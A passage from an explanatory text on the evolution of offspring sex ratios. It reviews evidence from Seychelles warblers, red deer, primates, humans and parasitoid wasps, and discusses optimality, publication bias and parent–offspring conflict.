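The best-known evidence for both effects comes from the Seychelles warbler, a small insect-eating bird. About 320 adults live on Cousin, a 29-hectare island where every suitable territory is occupied, so young birds often have nowhere to breed. Some stay with their parents and help feed later chicks, and most of these helpers are female. Mothers usually lay one egg at a time, so most breeding attempts produce either a son or a daughter.

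In *Extreme adaptive modification in sex ratio of the Seychelles warbler's eggs*, Komdeur, Daan and colleagues (1997) found that pairs without helpers had 77 per cent sons on poor territories and 13 per cent on good ones. On good territories, pairs that already had two helpers switched to producing sons. When the researchers moved pairs from poor territories to good ones, the pairs switched from sons to daughters. The transfers are the strongest evidence here because the same parents changed their behaviour, so the pattern can't be due merely to different kinds of parents living on good and poor territories.

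### The warbler result did not recur

Later data from the same island show no such pattern. Borger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A path analysis disentangling determinants of natal dispersal*, analysed 808 offspring of 339 mothers from 1996 to 2018 and found that neither territory quality nor the presence of helpers affected the sex ratio. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect over those years anywhere near as large as the original. Even at the edge of the 95 per cent interval, going from a territory two standard deviations below average quality to one two standard deviations above it would lower the proportion of sons only from about 57 to 43 per cent.

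The two studies are not quite comparable, because Komdeur's team examined nestlings, while many of the later birds were caught after leaving the nest. Deaths among chicks could in principle have hidden a bias in the eggs. But if 87 per cent of the chicks on good territories were daughters, about 85 per cent of those daughters would have to die to equalise the sexes, even if every son survived. On poor territories, about 70 per cent of the sons would have to die. It is hard to see why deaths would fall mainly on daughters in good territories and on sons in poor ones.

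Another possibility is that the birds' circumstances changed. The island was once a coconut plantation, and its native forest has been growing back. Daughters used to be more likely than sons to stay at home, but Eikenaar, Brouwer and colleagues (2010), in *Sex biased natal dispersal is not a fixed trait*, found that this difference disappeared over 20 years and that the female bias among helpers weakened. If daughters no longer help or compete much more than sons do, parents have less reason to adjust the sex of their young.

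In *The effect of environmental change on plastic sex-ratio strategies*, Borger, Komdeur and colleagues used simulations to test whether better territories could have removed the pattern. The simulated birds kept adjusting their sex ratios, but the territory quality at which they switched from sons to daughters changed. However, daughters in these simulations were always more helpful than sons and more likely to stay, so the results don't rule out an explanation based on the changes that Eikenaar and colleagues found. The pattern was already missing from 1996 to 2000, immediately after the original study, which is a more serious problem for any explanation based on gradual change. The 1997 finding may have been real for those birds in those years, but it isn't an established example of how the species behaves.

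Even a reliable pattern would not have shown why mothers adjust. In *The evolution of sex ratio strategies in cooperative breeders*, Borger, Weissing and colleagues simulated birds on 1,000 territories and let their sex ratio rules evolve. With settings based on the warbler, mothers evolved to produce daughters on good territories and sons on poor ones. Nearly the same rule evolved when the sexes were equally likely to stay but daughters helped more, and also when nobody helped but sons left home more often. In the last case, mothers on poor territories produced sons to reduce competition. This made daughters scarcer in the population and therefore more valuable to mothers on good territories, as Fisher's argument predicts.

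In some runs, a rule based on territory quality evolved by chance even though the sexes did not differ. This can happen because many mixtures of strategies give a population equal numbers of sons and daughters. A sex ratio that varies with the environment therefore does not by itself show that the variation benefits the mother.

### Do birds with more useful helpers adjust more?

Selection should favour sex-ratio adjustment more strongly in species where helpers bring larger benefits. Griffin, Sheldon and West tested this in 2005, in *Cooperative breeders adjust offspring sex ratios to produce helpful helpers*, by combining earlier studies of birds and mammals. They found that mothers did adjust more in those species. Comparing species in this way is a better test than asking whether mothers adjust on average, because it also predicts where they should adjust little or not at all.

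Many more studies had appeared by 2017, when *Sex Allocation Patterns across Cooperatively Breeding Birds* (Khwaja, Hatchwell and colleagues) first tested whether birds produce more of the helping sex overall. Across 28 species, helpers were on average 80 per cent male and broods only 52 per cent male, and species with more male helpers did not have more sons. This counts only mildly against strategic reasoning, because in formal models the overall bias can favour either sex, depending on how a species lives.

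Their second, more direct test covered 16 species in which researchers had checked whether mothers with little or no help produced more of the helping sex. Mothers did so in seven species and did the opposite in seven, and researchers had not reported the direction for the other two. The average effect was almost exactly zero. Effects had also shrunk over the years, perhaps partly because striking results were easier to publish at first.

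An average effect of zero doesn't contradict Griffin and colleagues' claim that adjustment varies with the benefit of help. But we would also expect effects to split evenly between the predicted direction and the opposite one if most of them were noise. The benefit of help is also hard to measure. Downing, Griffin and Cornwallis report in *The benefits of help in cooperative birds* (2020) that in 10 of 19 species, researchers detected no benefit when they allowed for the quality of the breeders and their territories. The prediction can fail even where helpers are useful. In *No Evidence for Adaptive Sex Ratio Adjustment in a Cooperatively Breeding Bird* (2023), Hendrix and Riehl studied 553 nestlings of such a species and found that mothers did not adjust the sex ratio of their offspring.

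### Sex chromosomes or poor information?

The obvious explanation for the difference between birds and wasps is that a mother wasp controls whether each egg is fertilised, while a chick's sex depends on which of its mother's two different sex chromosomes goes into the egg. To adjust the sex ratio of her eggs, a mother bird would have to influence which chromosome that is, and nobody has found consistent evidence of how she could.

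Stuart West and Ben Sheldon compared birds and wasps in 2002 and concluded that sex chromosomes do not necessarily prevent mothers from adjusting the sex ratio of their offspring. The case for adjustment in birds looked stronger then than it does now, because most of the negative results on helpers had not yet appeared. But some birds do depart from equal numbers, such as the bell miner, whose helpers are nearly all male and whose hatchlings are 58 per cent male.

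West and Sheldon also found that adjustment depends on how well parents can predict the environment their offspring will face. This could explain some of the failures in birds. A wasp that lays on a fly pupa can judge how much food her larva will have, because the pupa will not grow. Long-tailed tits and riflemen get helpers only after the chicks have hatched, and these helpers are often birds that have failed to breed or that live on separate territories. When a mother lays her eggs, she therefore can't know how much help she will have, and Khwaja and colleagues suggest this as one reason why she does not adjust the sex of her chicks.

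Vertebrates with sex chromosomes adjust their offspring's sex ratio less than haplodiploid insects and mites do. But biologists have studied vertebrates mainly for the effects of helping, and invertebrates mainly for competition between relatives, which produces stronger adjustment. The difference may therefore come from how much mothers gain by adjusting rather than from their chromosomes. Comparisons among invertebrates avoid some of this confusion, and they show that species whose way of determining sex might be expected to limit mothers adjust no less than haplodiploid species do.

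## Do mammal mothers in good condition have more sons?

A male caribou in good condition can keep other males away from the females and father many calves, while a weak male may father none. A female's condition makes less difference to how many calves she has. Trivers and Willard (1973) used this contrast in *Natural Selection of Parental Ability to Vary the Sex Ratio of Offspring* to derive the best-known prediction about sex ratios in mammals, which is that mothers in good condition should have more sons and mothers in poor condition should have more daughters. The same logic applies to wasps that put daughters on large hosts, except that their daughters gain more from a good start than their sons do.

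The Trivers–Willard hypothesis rests on three assumptions.

1. Mothers in better condition raise young in better condition.
2. The difference between the young lasts into adulthood.
3. It affects the reproduction of males more than that of females.

### When the better sex depends on the mother

Suppose 100 mothers each raise one calf. Half the mothers are in good condition and half are in poor condition, and each calf grows up in the same condition as its mother. A daughter in good condition has 5 young, and one in poor condition has 3. A son in good condition gets four times as many matings as one in poor condition.

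If each group of mothers has equal numbers of sons and daughters, the daughters will have 200 young in total. The sons father the same 200, which comes to 6.4 for each son in good condition and 1.6 for each son in poor condition. A mother in good condition therefore has more grandchildren through a son (6.4 versus 5), and a mother in poor condition has more through a daughter (3 versus 1.6).

These payoffs change once mothers act on them. If every mother in good condition had a son and every other mother had a daughter, 50 sons would share 150 young, or 3 each. A mother in good condition would then do better with a daughter, who would have 5. The population is stable when mothers in poor condition have only daughters and mothers in good condition have sons 80 per cent of the time. There are then 40 sons and 60 daughters, and a calf in good condition has 5 young on average, whichever sex it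 is.

Trivers and Willard expected the two groups' deviations to "tend to cancel out" across the population. In this example the deviations leave an excess of daughters, but they would cancel exactly if condition made no difference to daughters. Wild and West (2007), in *A Sex Allocation Theory for Vertebrates*, show that the population can also have an excess of sons if daughters stay near home and compete with one another. They therefore consider it generally misguided to test the theory by looking for a bias in the population's sex ratio. A test has to compare the offspring sex ratios of mothers in better and worse condition.

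### The red deer of Rum

The best-known comparison is of red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues reported in 1984 that dominant hinds (females) had a higher proportion of sons than subordinate hinds. Their follow-up, *Great expectations* (1986), also reported that sons were more successful than daughters when the mother was above the median rank, while daughters were more successful when the mother was subordinate.

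This is much better evidence than a link between rank and sex ratio alone, because it shows that which sex was better to produce depended on the mother. The third assumption also has direct support. In *Early determinants of lifetime reproductive success differ between the sexes*, Kruuk, Clutton-Brock and colleagues found that higher birth weight increased the lifetime breeding success of males on Rum but not of females.

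*Population density affects sex ratio variation in red deer* (Kruuk et al., 1999) found that dominant hinds no longer had more sons once the population had become dense, a change that took only about two generations. The proportion of males among all calves also fell as density and winter rainfall rose, both of which make food harder to get during pregnancy. Hinds had fewer calves under these conditions too, which suggests that they were losing male fetuses more often than female ones.

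Whether the decline in sons supports the hypothesis depends on the comparison. Underfed mothers had fewer sons, as predicted, and Trivers and Willard had cited similar findings in deer as support. They had also suggested that mothers might adjust the sex ratio partly through the deaths of male fetuses. But dominant hinds should still have had more sons than subordinate ones, and they did not. Male fetuses may simply die more easily when food is short, whether or not their mothers gain anything from it. Trivers and Willard thought it most unlikely that such large variations in sex ratio made no difference to the mothers, but they had no measurements of what mothers gained.

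Kruuk and colleagues compared their results with other studies of ungulates (hoofed mammals) and concluded that researchers had found the predicted pattern only in populations below carrying capacity, the number of animals the habitat can support. This may be a real limit on when mothers adjust the sex ratio of their offspring, but nobody had included it in the prediction beforehand.

### Averages across many studies

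*Maternal dominance, maternal condition, and offspring sex ratio in ungulate mammals* (Sheldon and West, 2004) combined 37 studies of 18 ungulate species. The average correlation between a mother's condition and her proportion of sons was weak but statistically significant, at 0.09. If half the mothers were in good condition and half in poor condition, a correlation of that size across births would mean about 54.5 per cent sons for mothers in good condition and 45.5 per cent for those in poor condition.

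The correlation was between 0.17 and 0.25 in studies that measured condition before conception or used dominance rank, but 0.05 to 0.06 in studies that measured the mother's body after conception. It was also stronger in species with longer pregnancies and in species whose males are much larger than females. The last result is encouraging because males are usually much larger in species where they compete intensely for mates, and this competition makes a son's condition matter.

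Cameron's *Facultative adjustment of mammalian sex ratios in support of the Trivers-Willard hypothesis* (2004) reviewed mammals more widely. According to Discover's *The Biology of Sex Ratios*, 34 per cent of the 422 studies in the review supported the hypothesis and 8.5 per cent found the opposite. Both figures are well above the 2.5 per cent or so that would find a significant effect in each direction by chance if mothers never adjusted their offspring's sex ratio and each study made one test at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Some species may do the opposite of what Trivers and Willard predicted, or researchers may have been more likely to publish significant results than null ones.

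The results were much more consistent when researchers measured condition around conception. In 22 of 25 such studies, mothers in good condition had more sons. Cameron had some reason to expect this, having already found that in wild horses only condition at conception gave a consistent result. But Silk and Strum (2010) point out in *Maternal Condition Does Not Influence Birth Sex Ratios in Anubis Baboons* that nearly half of the significant results in this group came from rodents. The pattern was also less consistent in marsupials, seals and primates.

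The two reviews disagree about what to measure. Cameron considers rank a poor substitute for physical condition, while Sheldon and West found larger effects for rank and suggest that rank better predicts how much food a mother can get later. Either view could be right, and the better measure could differ between species. A researcher who can choose between the measures after seeing the data has two chances to find an effect.

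In primates, even the average effect is missing. Brown and Silk (2002), in *Reconsidering the null hypothesis*, combined studies of rank and sex ratio and found a mean difference of zero between high- and low-ranking mothers. The differences were smaller in larger samples, as they would be if they were mostly due to chance, which can easily produce seven sons in ten births but hardly ever seven hundred in a thousand.

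Silk and Strum then tested Cameron's suggestion that condition at conception would give clearer results. They used 204 births to 79 wild baboons in Kenya. Four times a month, observers had scored the baboons' condition from signs such as hair loss and how visible the ribs and pelvis were. Neither condition nor rank predicted the sex of the infant. The scores were informative, because mothers in poor condition took longer to become fertile again after a birth. But a sample this small would miss a correlation as weak as the ungulate average about three times in four, so the study is evidence only against a fairly strong effect.

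### When a good mother should have daughters

Counting grandchildren works well for wasps, but it can give the wrong answer when mothers pass their advantages on unequally to sons and daughters. In many primates, a daughter takes on a rank close to her mother's. A dominant mother's son might therefore father six young of average rank, while her daughter would have four of high rank. If each high-ranking grandchild leaves twice as many descendants as an average one, the daughter's four are worth eight average grandchildren, and the mother should prefer a daughter.

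Olof Leimar showed in 1996 that this can reverse the Trivers–Willard prediction. The relevant quantity is reproductive value, which counts offspring weighted by how much each will contribute to later generations. Measuring it may require following several generations, so most field studies use simpler counts.

Wild and West found that the same reversal can happen even when rank isn't inherited. In their model, each mother breeds on a good or a poor patch of land. All the sons leave, but some daughters stay and may take over the patch. Daughters who stay compete with one another, which makes them less valuable, but a daughter from a good patch is more likely than her brother to breed on a good patch.

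The outcome depends on how much more sons gain from a good start than daughters do. In one set of calculations, a good patch multiplied a son's competitive ability by 2.5 and a daughter's by 1.5. Over a wide range of conditions, mothers on good patches had more sons, as Trivers and Willard predicted. In another set, the multipliers were 7.7 and 7.2, and at some dispersal rates mothers on good patches had mainly daughters, while those on poor patches had only sons. All three original assumptions held in both cases.

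Trivers and Willard also suggested that parents in good condition might favour sons in the care they give after birth. Veller, Haig and Nowak (2016), in *The Trivers–Willard hypothesis*, show that this is a separate prediction from the one about sex ratio at birth, and that it often doesn't follow. If better condition always increases a son's success more than a daughter's, a mother with one of each should invest more in the son, even if she is in poor condition. Evidence that mothers in poor condition favour their sons may therefore be consistent with the theory.

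### How could a mother influence the sex of her young?

Because male mammals produce X- and Y-bearing sperm in about equal numbers, a mother could change the sex ratio only by influencing which sperm succeed or which embryos survive. An embryo lost early has used less of her time and energy than one lost late, so researchers have looked mainly at the days around conception.

Glucose is the leading candidate for the mechanism. Cameron cites evidence that high glucose favours the development of male embryos a few days old, which could link a well-fed mother to sons without any specialised way of choosing their sex. *Sex ratios at birth vary with environmental harshness but not maternal condition* (2019) describes supporting evidence from cattle and mice, but also points out that stress raises a mother's glucose, and yet stressed mothers tend to have fewer sons. Even if glucose affects the sex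 ratio, this would not show that selection favoured the effect, because male and female embryos might differ in metabolism for other reasons.

### Wealth and sons in humans

Trivers and Willard extended their argument to humans by treating socioeconomic status as condition. Cameron and Dalerum (2009), in *A Trivers-Willard Effect in Contemporary Humans*, found that 60 per cent of billionaires' children were sons, and that these children's mothers had more grandchildren through sons than through daughters. But the sample is small and extreme, and women who were billionaires themselves had fewer sons than women who had children with billionaires. *Socioeconomic status influences sex ratios in a Chinese rural population* (2017) reports an effect in the predicted direction, but parents there may have used selective abortion or treated sons and daughters differently, which could explain the result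 without any biological effect in the womb.

In *Socioeconomic status and sex ratio in the contemporary Hungarian population*, Sarkadi, Szász and Rosivall (2024) analysed questionnaires from 3,791 adults. They first tested whether a better-off childhood affects men's number of children differently from women's, as the hypothesis assumes. Among 1,572 people who had probably finished having children, it did not. The hypothesis therefore gave no reason to expect richer parents to have more sons, and across the country they did not. The much larger Swedish study of cousins also suggests that wealth has no strong effect. Wealth runs in families, so a strong effect would have made cousins resemble one another in sex, and they did not. An effect of about one percentage point could still have gone undetected.

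### Can the hypothesis fail?

The hypothesis is very hard to refute in its general form. As Veller and colleagues note, Trivers and Willard never defined condition, and their evidence included stressed pigs, large litters in mink and the social status of human parents. Researchers who find that dominant mothers have more daughters could suggest that daughters inherit their mothers' rank. The absence of a pattern could mean that the two effects balance, that the population is too dense or that the researchers measured condition at the wrong time. Each explanation needs its own test, as with the fig wasps' surplus of daughters.

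The hypothesis also predicts much less precisely than Hamilton's formula does for wasps. In the simplest models, at least one group of mothers should produce only one sex. In the caribou example above, mothers in good condition had 80 per cent sons and the others had none, whereas the ungulate averages imply a gap of roughly 9 to 25 percentage points between the two groups. Wild and West show that limited dispersal by daughters can lead mothers in both groups to have both sons and daughters, but nobody has used their model to predict the size of the gap in a particular species before measuring it.

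More specific versions of the hypothesis can be proved wrong. Wild and West argue that mothers should adjust the sex ratio more in species where condition matters especially to males and where daughters compete less with their relatives. Sheldon and West's finding about species with large males fits the first part, but it might also arise because male fetuses in those species need more food and die more often when it is scarce. To test a single species, researchers would have to choose the measure of condition in advance and count the descendants of sons and daughters born to mothers in good and poor condition. The Rum studies came closest to this, but predictions based on their early results would have been wrong about the later ones.

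## Do these results show that selection produces optimal traits, or were the successes picked out?

Almost all biologists accept that natural selection influences sex ratios. The claim that it makes them optimal is much stronger. How well the evidence supports that claim depends on how closely individual organisms match the predictions and whether the published results are a fair sample, since biologists may have reported and cited successes more readily than failures.

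### How much does selection explain?

Orzack and Sober separate three propositions about a trait in a given population.

- Selection played some role in its evolution.
- Selection was an important cause of it.
- Selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is locally optimal.

Selection can play a role without being important. In a population of 100, a gene variant with an advantage of one part in ten thousand will spread or vanish mostly by luck. Even when selection is important, it may not be sufficient to produce the best trait in everyone. In parts of Africa, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with two copies or none, because one copy protects against malaria, and so selection keeps the variant common. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average only half of the children will have one copy, so selection can't give everyone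 the best combination.

"Locally optimal" means better than the alternatives that could realistically arise in that population. Elephants might escape more predators if they could fly, but their traits can still be locally optimal because flight could not realistically arise in elephants. To test whether selection is sufficient, a biologist compares the organisms with a model in which selection is the only force. Selection is sufficient if the model fits so well that adding luck, mutation or genetic constraints would not significantly improve its predictions. Adaptationism is the thesis that selection is sufficient for most traits above the molecular level.

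A population average can show at most that selection was important, not that it was sufficient to explain a trait, because a population can be in an evolutionarily stable state without each mother following the evolutionarily stable strategy. If half the mothers have only sons and the other half only daughters, selection may explain the population's equal sex ratio, but it doesn't explain why a particular mother has only sons.

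Under local mate competition, differences between mothers matter more, because a mother with the wrong ratio has fewer grandchildren even if the population's average is right. Orzack and Sober therefore argue that a trait should be called optimal only if the data match the prediction by an explicit statistical standard and individuals do not differ in how well they match it.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that allowed both checks. One concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which stocks a burrow with insects for her young. A female can dig a burrow or enter one that another female has dug. She makes this decision about a dozen times in her six-week adult life. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction, and females did not differ significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober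 accept this as a case of optimal behaviour, although the same model failed in Michigan. With only a dozen decisions per female, real differences between females would be easy to miss, and Orzack and Sober acknowledge that too little data biases the test in favour of optimality.

### Twelve strains of jewel wasp

In the other set of studies, Orzack and colleagues used 12 strains of jewel wasp from one population. Each strain descended from a single female, so its members were genetically very similar, and measuring many of them was roughly like measuring one wasp many times. The researchers recorded the sex ratios that females produced when alone, when laying on a host that already carried eggs, and when sharing hosts with different numbers of other females.

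Most strains followed the predicted trend in all three situations, but none met the quantitative standard. For females laying in groups, the standard was based on a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the observed sex ratios rise in exactly the predicted order. Its 95 per cent confidence interval had to reach 0.95, and no strain's did. The strains also differed significantly in how well they fitted the predictions. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was an important cause of these sex ratios but that the data do not support optimality.

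The standard is lenient in that a strain could score a perfect 1 while producing half the predicted proportion of sons every time. But it is also severe because, as Greeff and Newman point out, the correlation falls when ratios vary around the best one or when researchers mismeasure the conditions that the prediction depends on. Failing the test therefore doesn't show how far the mothers were from the best ratios or how many grandchildren they lost.

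The differences between strains are harder to dismiss. In *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues (2011) crossed two strains from a single Dutch population. Females laying alone averaged 13 per cent sons in one strain and 23 per cent in the other. If females always laid alone, those in the second strain would have about 11 per cent fewer daughters from the same number of eggs, a substantial loss.

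But we should expect some inherited variation even if selection is working well. The same group had earlier found that a mutation shifting the sex ratio by about 1 per cent arises every 5 to 60 generations, and that selection removes such mutations slowly when they barely reduce fitness. The group calculated that this should leave more variation than any study had observed. They suggest that the genes involved also affect other traits, which would make selection remove the mutations faster. A large enough experiment will probably find inherited differences in almost any trait, so finding some is weak evidence that genetics has kept the wasps from the best ratio. Orzack and Sober think genetics probably has done this in the jewel wasp, but they call it unproven.

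### Readers who disagreed about the same data

Without an agreed standard, biologists can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Orzack and Sober give the example of Werren's results for second mothers on a host. Thornhill and Alcock wrote in 1983 that the predictions "are met with incredible precision". In 1985, Robert Trivers drew readers' attention to the close fit, alongside a plot that omitted some of the more deviant points. A year later, Egbert Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter".

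Statistics don't remove the problem entirely, because the result can depend on the choice of test. Hamilton's formula gives zero sons for a lone mother, so a single son is enough to reject the model under the standard goodness-of-fit test. The model might still pass a test based on correlation with the same data. Orzack and Sober see no general solution and ask only that researchers state which test they used, so that others can apply the same one.

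The conclusion also depends on which rival explanations a biologist considers. In 1994, Orzack and Sober thought it reasonable to accept the human sex ratio as optimal, partly because comparisons of families had shown no genetic variation in it. They set aside one rival explanation, fair segregation of the X and Y chromosomes, because slightly more than half of births are male. The Swedish study of cousins later used the same lack of genetic variation as evidence against Fisher's principle.

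### Were the successes picked out?

Small samples make selective reporting especially damaging. Suppose researchers compare 20 chicks from one group of mothers with 20 from another. The proportion of sons has to differ by about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 500 chicks in each group, a difference of about 6 points is enough. If journals mainly publish significant results, the published small studies will mostly show large effects, whether or not mothers adjust the sex ratio.

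The biologist A. Richard Palmer argued in 2000 that small samples and selective reporting could explain much of the apparent sex ratio adjustment in birds. In 2017, Booksmythe and colleagues combined studies of whether females with attractive mates have more sons. They found a weak average effect in the predicted direction, but it did not hold after they corrected for publication bias. Later studies failed to find adjustment in the Seychelles warbler and other birds with helpers, so it is reasonable to suspect the same problems in the earlier results for those birds. There are some grounds for suspecting them in the mammal studies too.

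Selective reporting can't plausibly explain the direction of the results in fig wasps. In 31 of the 33 data sets that Greeff and Kjellberg compared, the proportion of sons rose when a second foundress was present. If there were no real effect, rises and falls should be about equally common, so about 29 data sets showing a fall would have to be unreported. The mites that evolved under different intensities of mate competition are further evidence, since the experimenters imposed the conditions. Claims of a precise fit are more vulnerable to selective reporting, because a biologist can choose which species to cite and which points to plot.

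The choice of trait is also biased. Biologists study sex ratios partly because they expect the theory to work there, so even a perfect record would be little evidence about most traits. Orzack and Sober suggest that 40 or 50 properly designed studies of varied traits might settle whether adaptationism is true. They counted the jewel wasp's three sex ratio behaviours as a single trait in this tally because at least two are correlated.

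### What a failed prediction is good for

Many biologists who use these models, including Stuart West, treat a failed prediction as a sign that they have misunderstood the organism's circumstances. They would not say they are testing whether organisms are optimal. Greeff and Newman report that most researchers see the models as simplifications meant to guide their enquiries. For example, Shuker, West and colleagues extended Hamilton's theory to jewel wasp broods that emerge at different times, then tested the new predictions. The mothers responded in the predicted direction, though not by the predicted amount.

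Adding assumptions to a model that fits poorly is a good way to learn about wasps, but it supports optimality only if something limits which assumptions a researcher may add. Orzack and Sober would accept a revised model if there is independent reason to believe the new assumption and if individuals no longer differ in how well they fit the model. Greeff and Newman add that researchers who routinely overlook numerical misfits develop blind spots. After more than thirty years of work on jewel wasp sex ratios, they could cite only two studies of the population structure of wild jewel wasps, although the predictions depend on that structure.

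### The *Melittobia* puzzle

The hardest case for Hamilton's theory was a group of small parasitoid wasps called *Melittobia*. In several species, a lone mother has about 2 per cent sons, as expected. With ten unrelated mothers on a host, the formula for wasps predicts 44 per cent, but mothers in the laboratory hardly changed their proportion of sons when others laid on the same host. Mothers also share hosts in the wild, where one population of *Melittobia australica* had 1 to 36 mothers per host, with an average of 6.7.

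Researchers looked for an explanation in the males' behaviour. In *Individual sex ratios and offspring emergence patterns in a parasitoid wasp*, Abe, Kamimura and Shimada considered whether extra sons could be less valuable because males fight to the death. *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* (2014) tested another possibility, that siblings mate with each other more often than chance would predict, and found that they do not. It also reported that females with 10 or 20 per cent sons had higher fitness than females with the usual ratio. This was worse for the theory than a poor correlation, because the wasps seemed to be leaving fewer descendants than they could.

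In *Development of microsatellite markers and estimation of inbreeding frequency*, Abe and Pannebakker (2017) estimated from genetic data that 87 per cent of matings in one Japanese population, and nearly all in another, were between siblings. These rates were higher than the number of mothers per host implied, possibly because mothers sharing a host were often relatives.

Abe, Iritani and colleagues (2021), in *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps*, then found that how many sons wild mothers have depends on whether they have left the patch where they emerged. Mothers that stay lay eggs alongside close relatives and have very few sons, no matter how many mothers are present. Mothers that disperse meet unrelated females and have more sons when more females are present. The laboratory experiments had recreated the conditions of mothers that stay.

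Relatedness matters because a mother gains little if her son takes matings from her sister's son. If all the mothers on a host were genetically identical, it would make no difference whose sons mated, so they would do best to act as one mother and produce only enough sons to mate with their daughters. Relatedness may also explain the 2014 fitness result. A mother who has more sons than her neighbours can gain descendants while they lose some, but she loses some of the genetic benefit if those neighbours are close relatives.

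Keio University's *Mystery Solved of Wasps That Barely Produce Males* (2021) describes dispersal as an indirect cue to kinship, because a mother who has stayed near home is likely to be among kin. The wasps do not seem to recognise their relatives directly. When the study appeared, researchers did not yet know how a mother senses that she has travelled.

This explanation is much better than an excuse because it accounts for more than the shortage of sons. It implies that dispersing mothers should adjust their sex ratios, and they do. The genetic evidence of frequent sibling mating came from separate work four years earlier. The explanation also specifies what information a mother uses. By contrast, when jewel wasps failed to respond to relatedness, biologists could only suggest reasons why the wasps might not detect it or might benefit from ignoring it.

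It doesn't fully explain why there are so few sons. Daughters that stay at home have relatives around them, but they also compete with those relatives for places to lay eggs. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) models a population in which all mothers follow the same rule, and there these two effects almost cancel out. The paper then adds help between females, such as tunnelling out of the host's nest together, which makes daughters more valuable. By its main formula, ten mothers would still produce about 38 per cent sons even with the strongest possible help.

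Iritani and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions still differ greatly from the data on *Melittobia australica*, and they suggest that some constraint may limit what the mothers can do. A different equation for the benefits of help can make the predicted proportion of sons as small as one likes, but it relies on more restrictive assumptions. Choosing that equation because it fits would be much closer to an excuse, unless somebody measured how much the females help one another.

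### A puzzle that is still open

Wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus* also produce fewer sons than the theory predicts, typically about 10 per cent of the brood, and the number of mothers on a host has little effect on that proportion. The explanation for *Melittobia* doesn't work here, because the relatedness of the mothers seems to have little effect either. Mothers cooperate, staying for weeks to tend a shared brood, but the effect Iritani and colleagues calculated for this cooperation is too small to explain the shortage of sons.

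In *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (2023), Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues propose that a few dominant mothers produce nearly all the surviving sons. In one version of their model, all the mothers lay the same proportion of male eggs, but the dominant ones kill the sons of the others. With ten mothers, two of them dominant, the formula for haplodiploid species gives 30 per cent males among the eggs and 8 per cent among the adults.

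The idea has some independent support, because earlier observations had suggested that some mothers dominate the production of sons. *Sclerodermus* mothers sometimes eat young from the broods they tend, but nobody has direct evidence that they single out males. Researchers could test this version by determining the sex of the eggs. They would also have to establish separately how many mothers are dominant, because the same formula gives 26 per cent sons among the adults if five mothers are dominant instead of two.

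## Why should parents and offspring disagree, and who gets their way?

In most of the models so far, one individual makes the choice, usually the mother. But when a bird feeds her chicks, both she and they can affect how much food they get, and the amount that is best for her differs from the amount that is best for them. Robert Trivers explained why in 1974. Whatever a parent gives one offspring leaves less for the others, including those not yet born. A mother is equally related to all her young, so for her a loss to one cancels an equal gain to another. But a chick is half as closely related to a full sibling as to itself, so it should take extra food even when its siblings lose more than it gains, as long as they lose less than twice as much.

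### How large is the disagreement?

Suppose x units of food raise a chick's expected survival by 8x − x² and lower that of its mother's later young by a total of 2x, measured in the same units. Each extra unit does the chick less good than the one before, while the loss to the later young stays at 2 per unit.

- The mother does best when the benefit minus the whole cost, 6x − x², is highest. This happens at x = 3.
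- If the later young are full siblings, the chick does best when the benefit minus half the cost, 7x − x², is highest, at x = 3.5.
- If they are half siblings, the chick should count only a quarter of the cost. The quantity is then 7.5x − x², which is highest at x = 3.75.

When a chick with full siblings gets 3.5 units instead of 3, it gains 0.75 and its siblings lose 1. The mother is worse off by 0.25, but the chick is better off by 0.25 because its siblings' loss counts only half as much as its own gain.

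The disagreement is limited, because both sides do better if the chick gets the first 3 units and neither gains from more than 3.5. Trivers applied the same reasoning to the length of parental care. As the young grow, they need care less and its cost to the mother rises. She should stop when the cost exceeds the benefit, but her offspring should resist until the cost is twice the benefit. Trivers expected conflict over weaning between those two points.

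### Does a selfish offspring pay for it later?

The zoologist Richard Alexander argued in the same year that parents should win. *Parent offspring conflict and manipulation* describes his paper as the first statement of his general theory of social behaviour, which included the new idea that parents manipulate their young. He objected to Trivers that a selfish chick grows up to have selfish chicks of its own, and raises fewer of them because each takes too much. A gene for this selfishness helps its carrier as a chick but harms it as a parent, and Alexander concluded that selection should remove the gene.

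We can check this by following a rare gene. Assume that families are large and that the loss caused by each chick's food is spread evenly over the mother's other young. If every chick takes 3 units, each gains 15 from its own food and loses 6 from its siblings' food, for a net gain of 9. Now suppose one parent carries a gene that makes a chick take 3.5 units. About half of that parent's chicks inherit the gene, so each chick's loss from its siblings' food rises from 6 to 6.5.

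| Chick | Gain from its own food | Loss from siblings' food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a family without the gene | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Carrier | 15.75 | 6.5 | 9.25 |
| Carrier's sibling without the gene | 15 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Alexander was right that the selfish parent's family does worse, since its chicks average 8.875 instead of 9. But the siblings without the gene bear the loss, while the carriers do better than chicks in other families, so the gene spreads. Once every chick has it, each scores 8.75, less than the original 9. Even so, a rare gene for taking only 3 units can't spread again, because its carriers would score 8.5.

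This calculation assumes that the chick controls how much it gets. If the mother controls it, a gene that makes her give more than 3 units reduces the number of young she raises, so the gene disappears. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that genetics therefore guarantees victory to neither side. In 1978, Geoffrey Parker and Mark Macnair used explicit genetic models to show that genes for demanding more than the amount that is best for the parent can spread. Alexander later accepted that basic Darwinian assumptions do not imply that parents win.

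Alexander had also suggested that apparent quarrels are an efficient way for parents and offspring to communicate about what is best for the parent. In *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, Trivers and Hare (1976) asked why efficient communication would involve kicking, biting and screaming, and why each side's estimate of the right amount of investment would be biased in its own favour. They also doubted that parents could enforce their interests by harsh punishment, because the more a parent has already invested in an offspring, the more the parent loses by harming it.

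### From battleground to resolution

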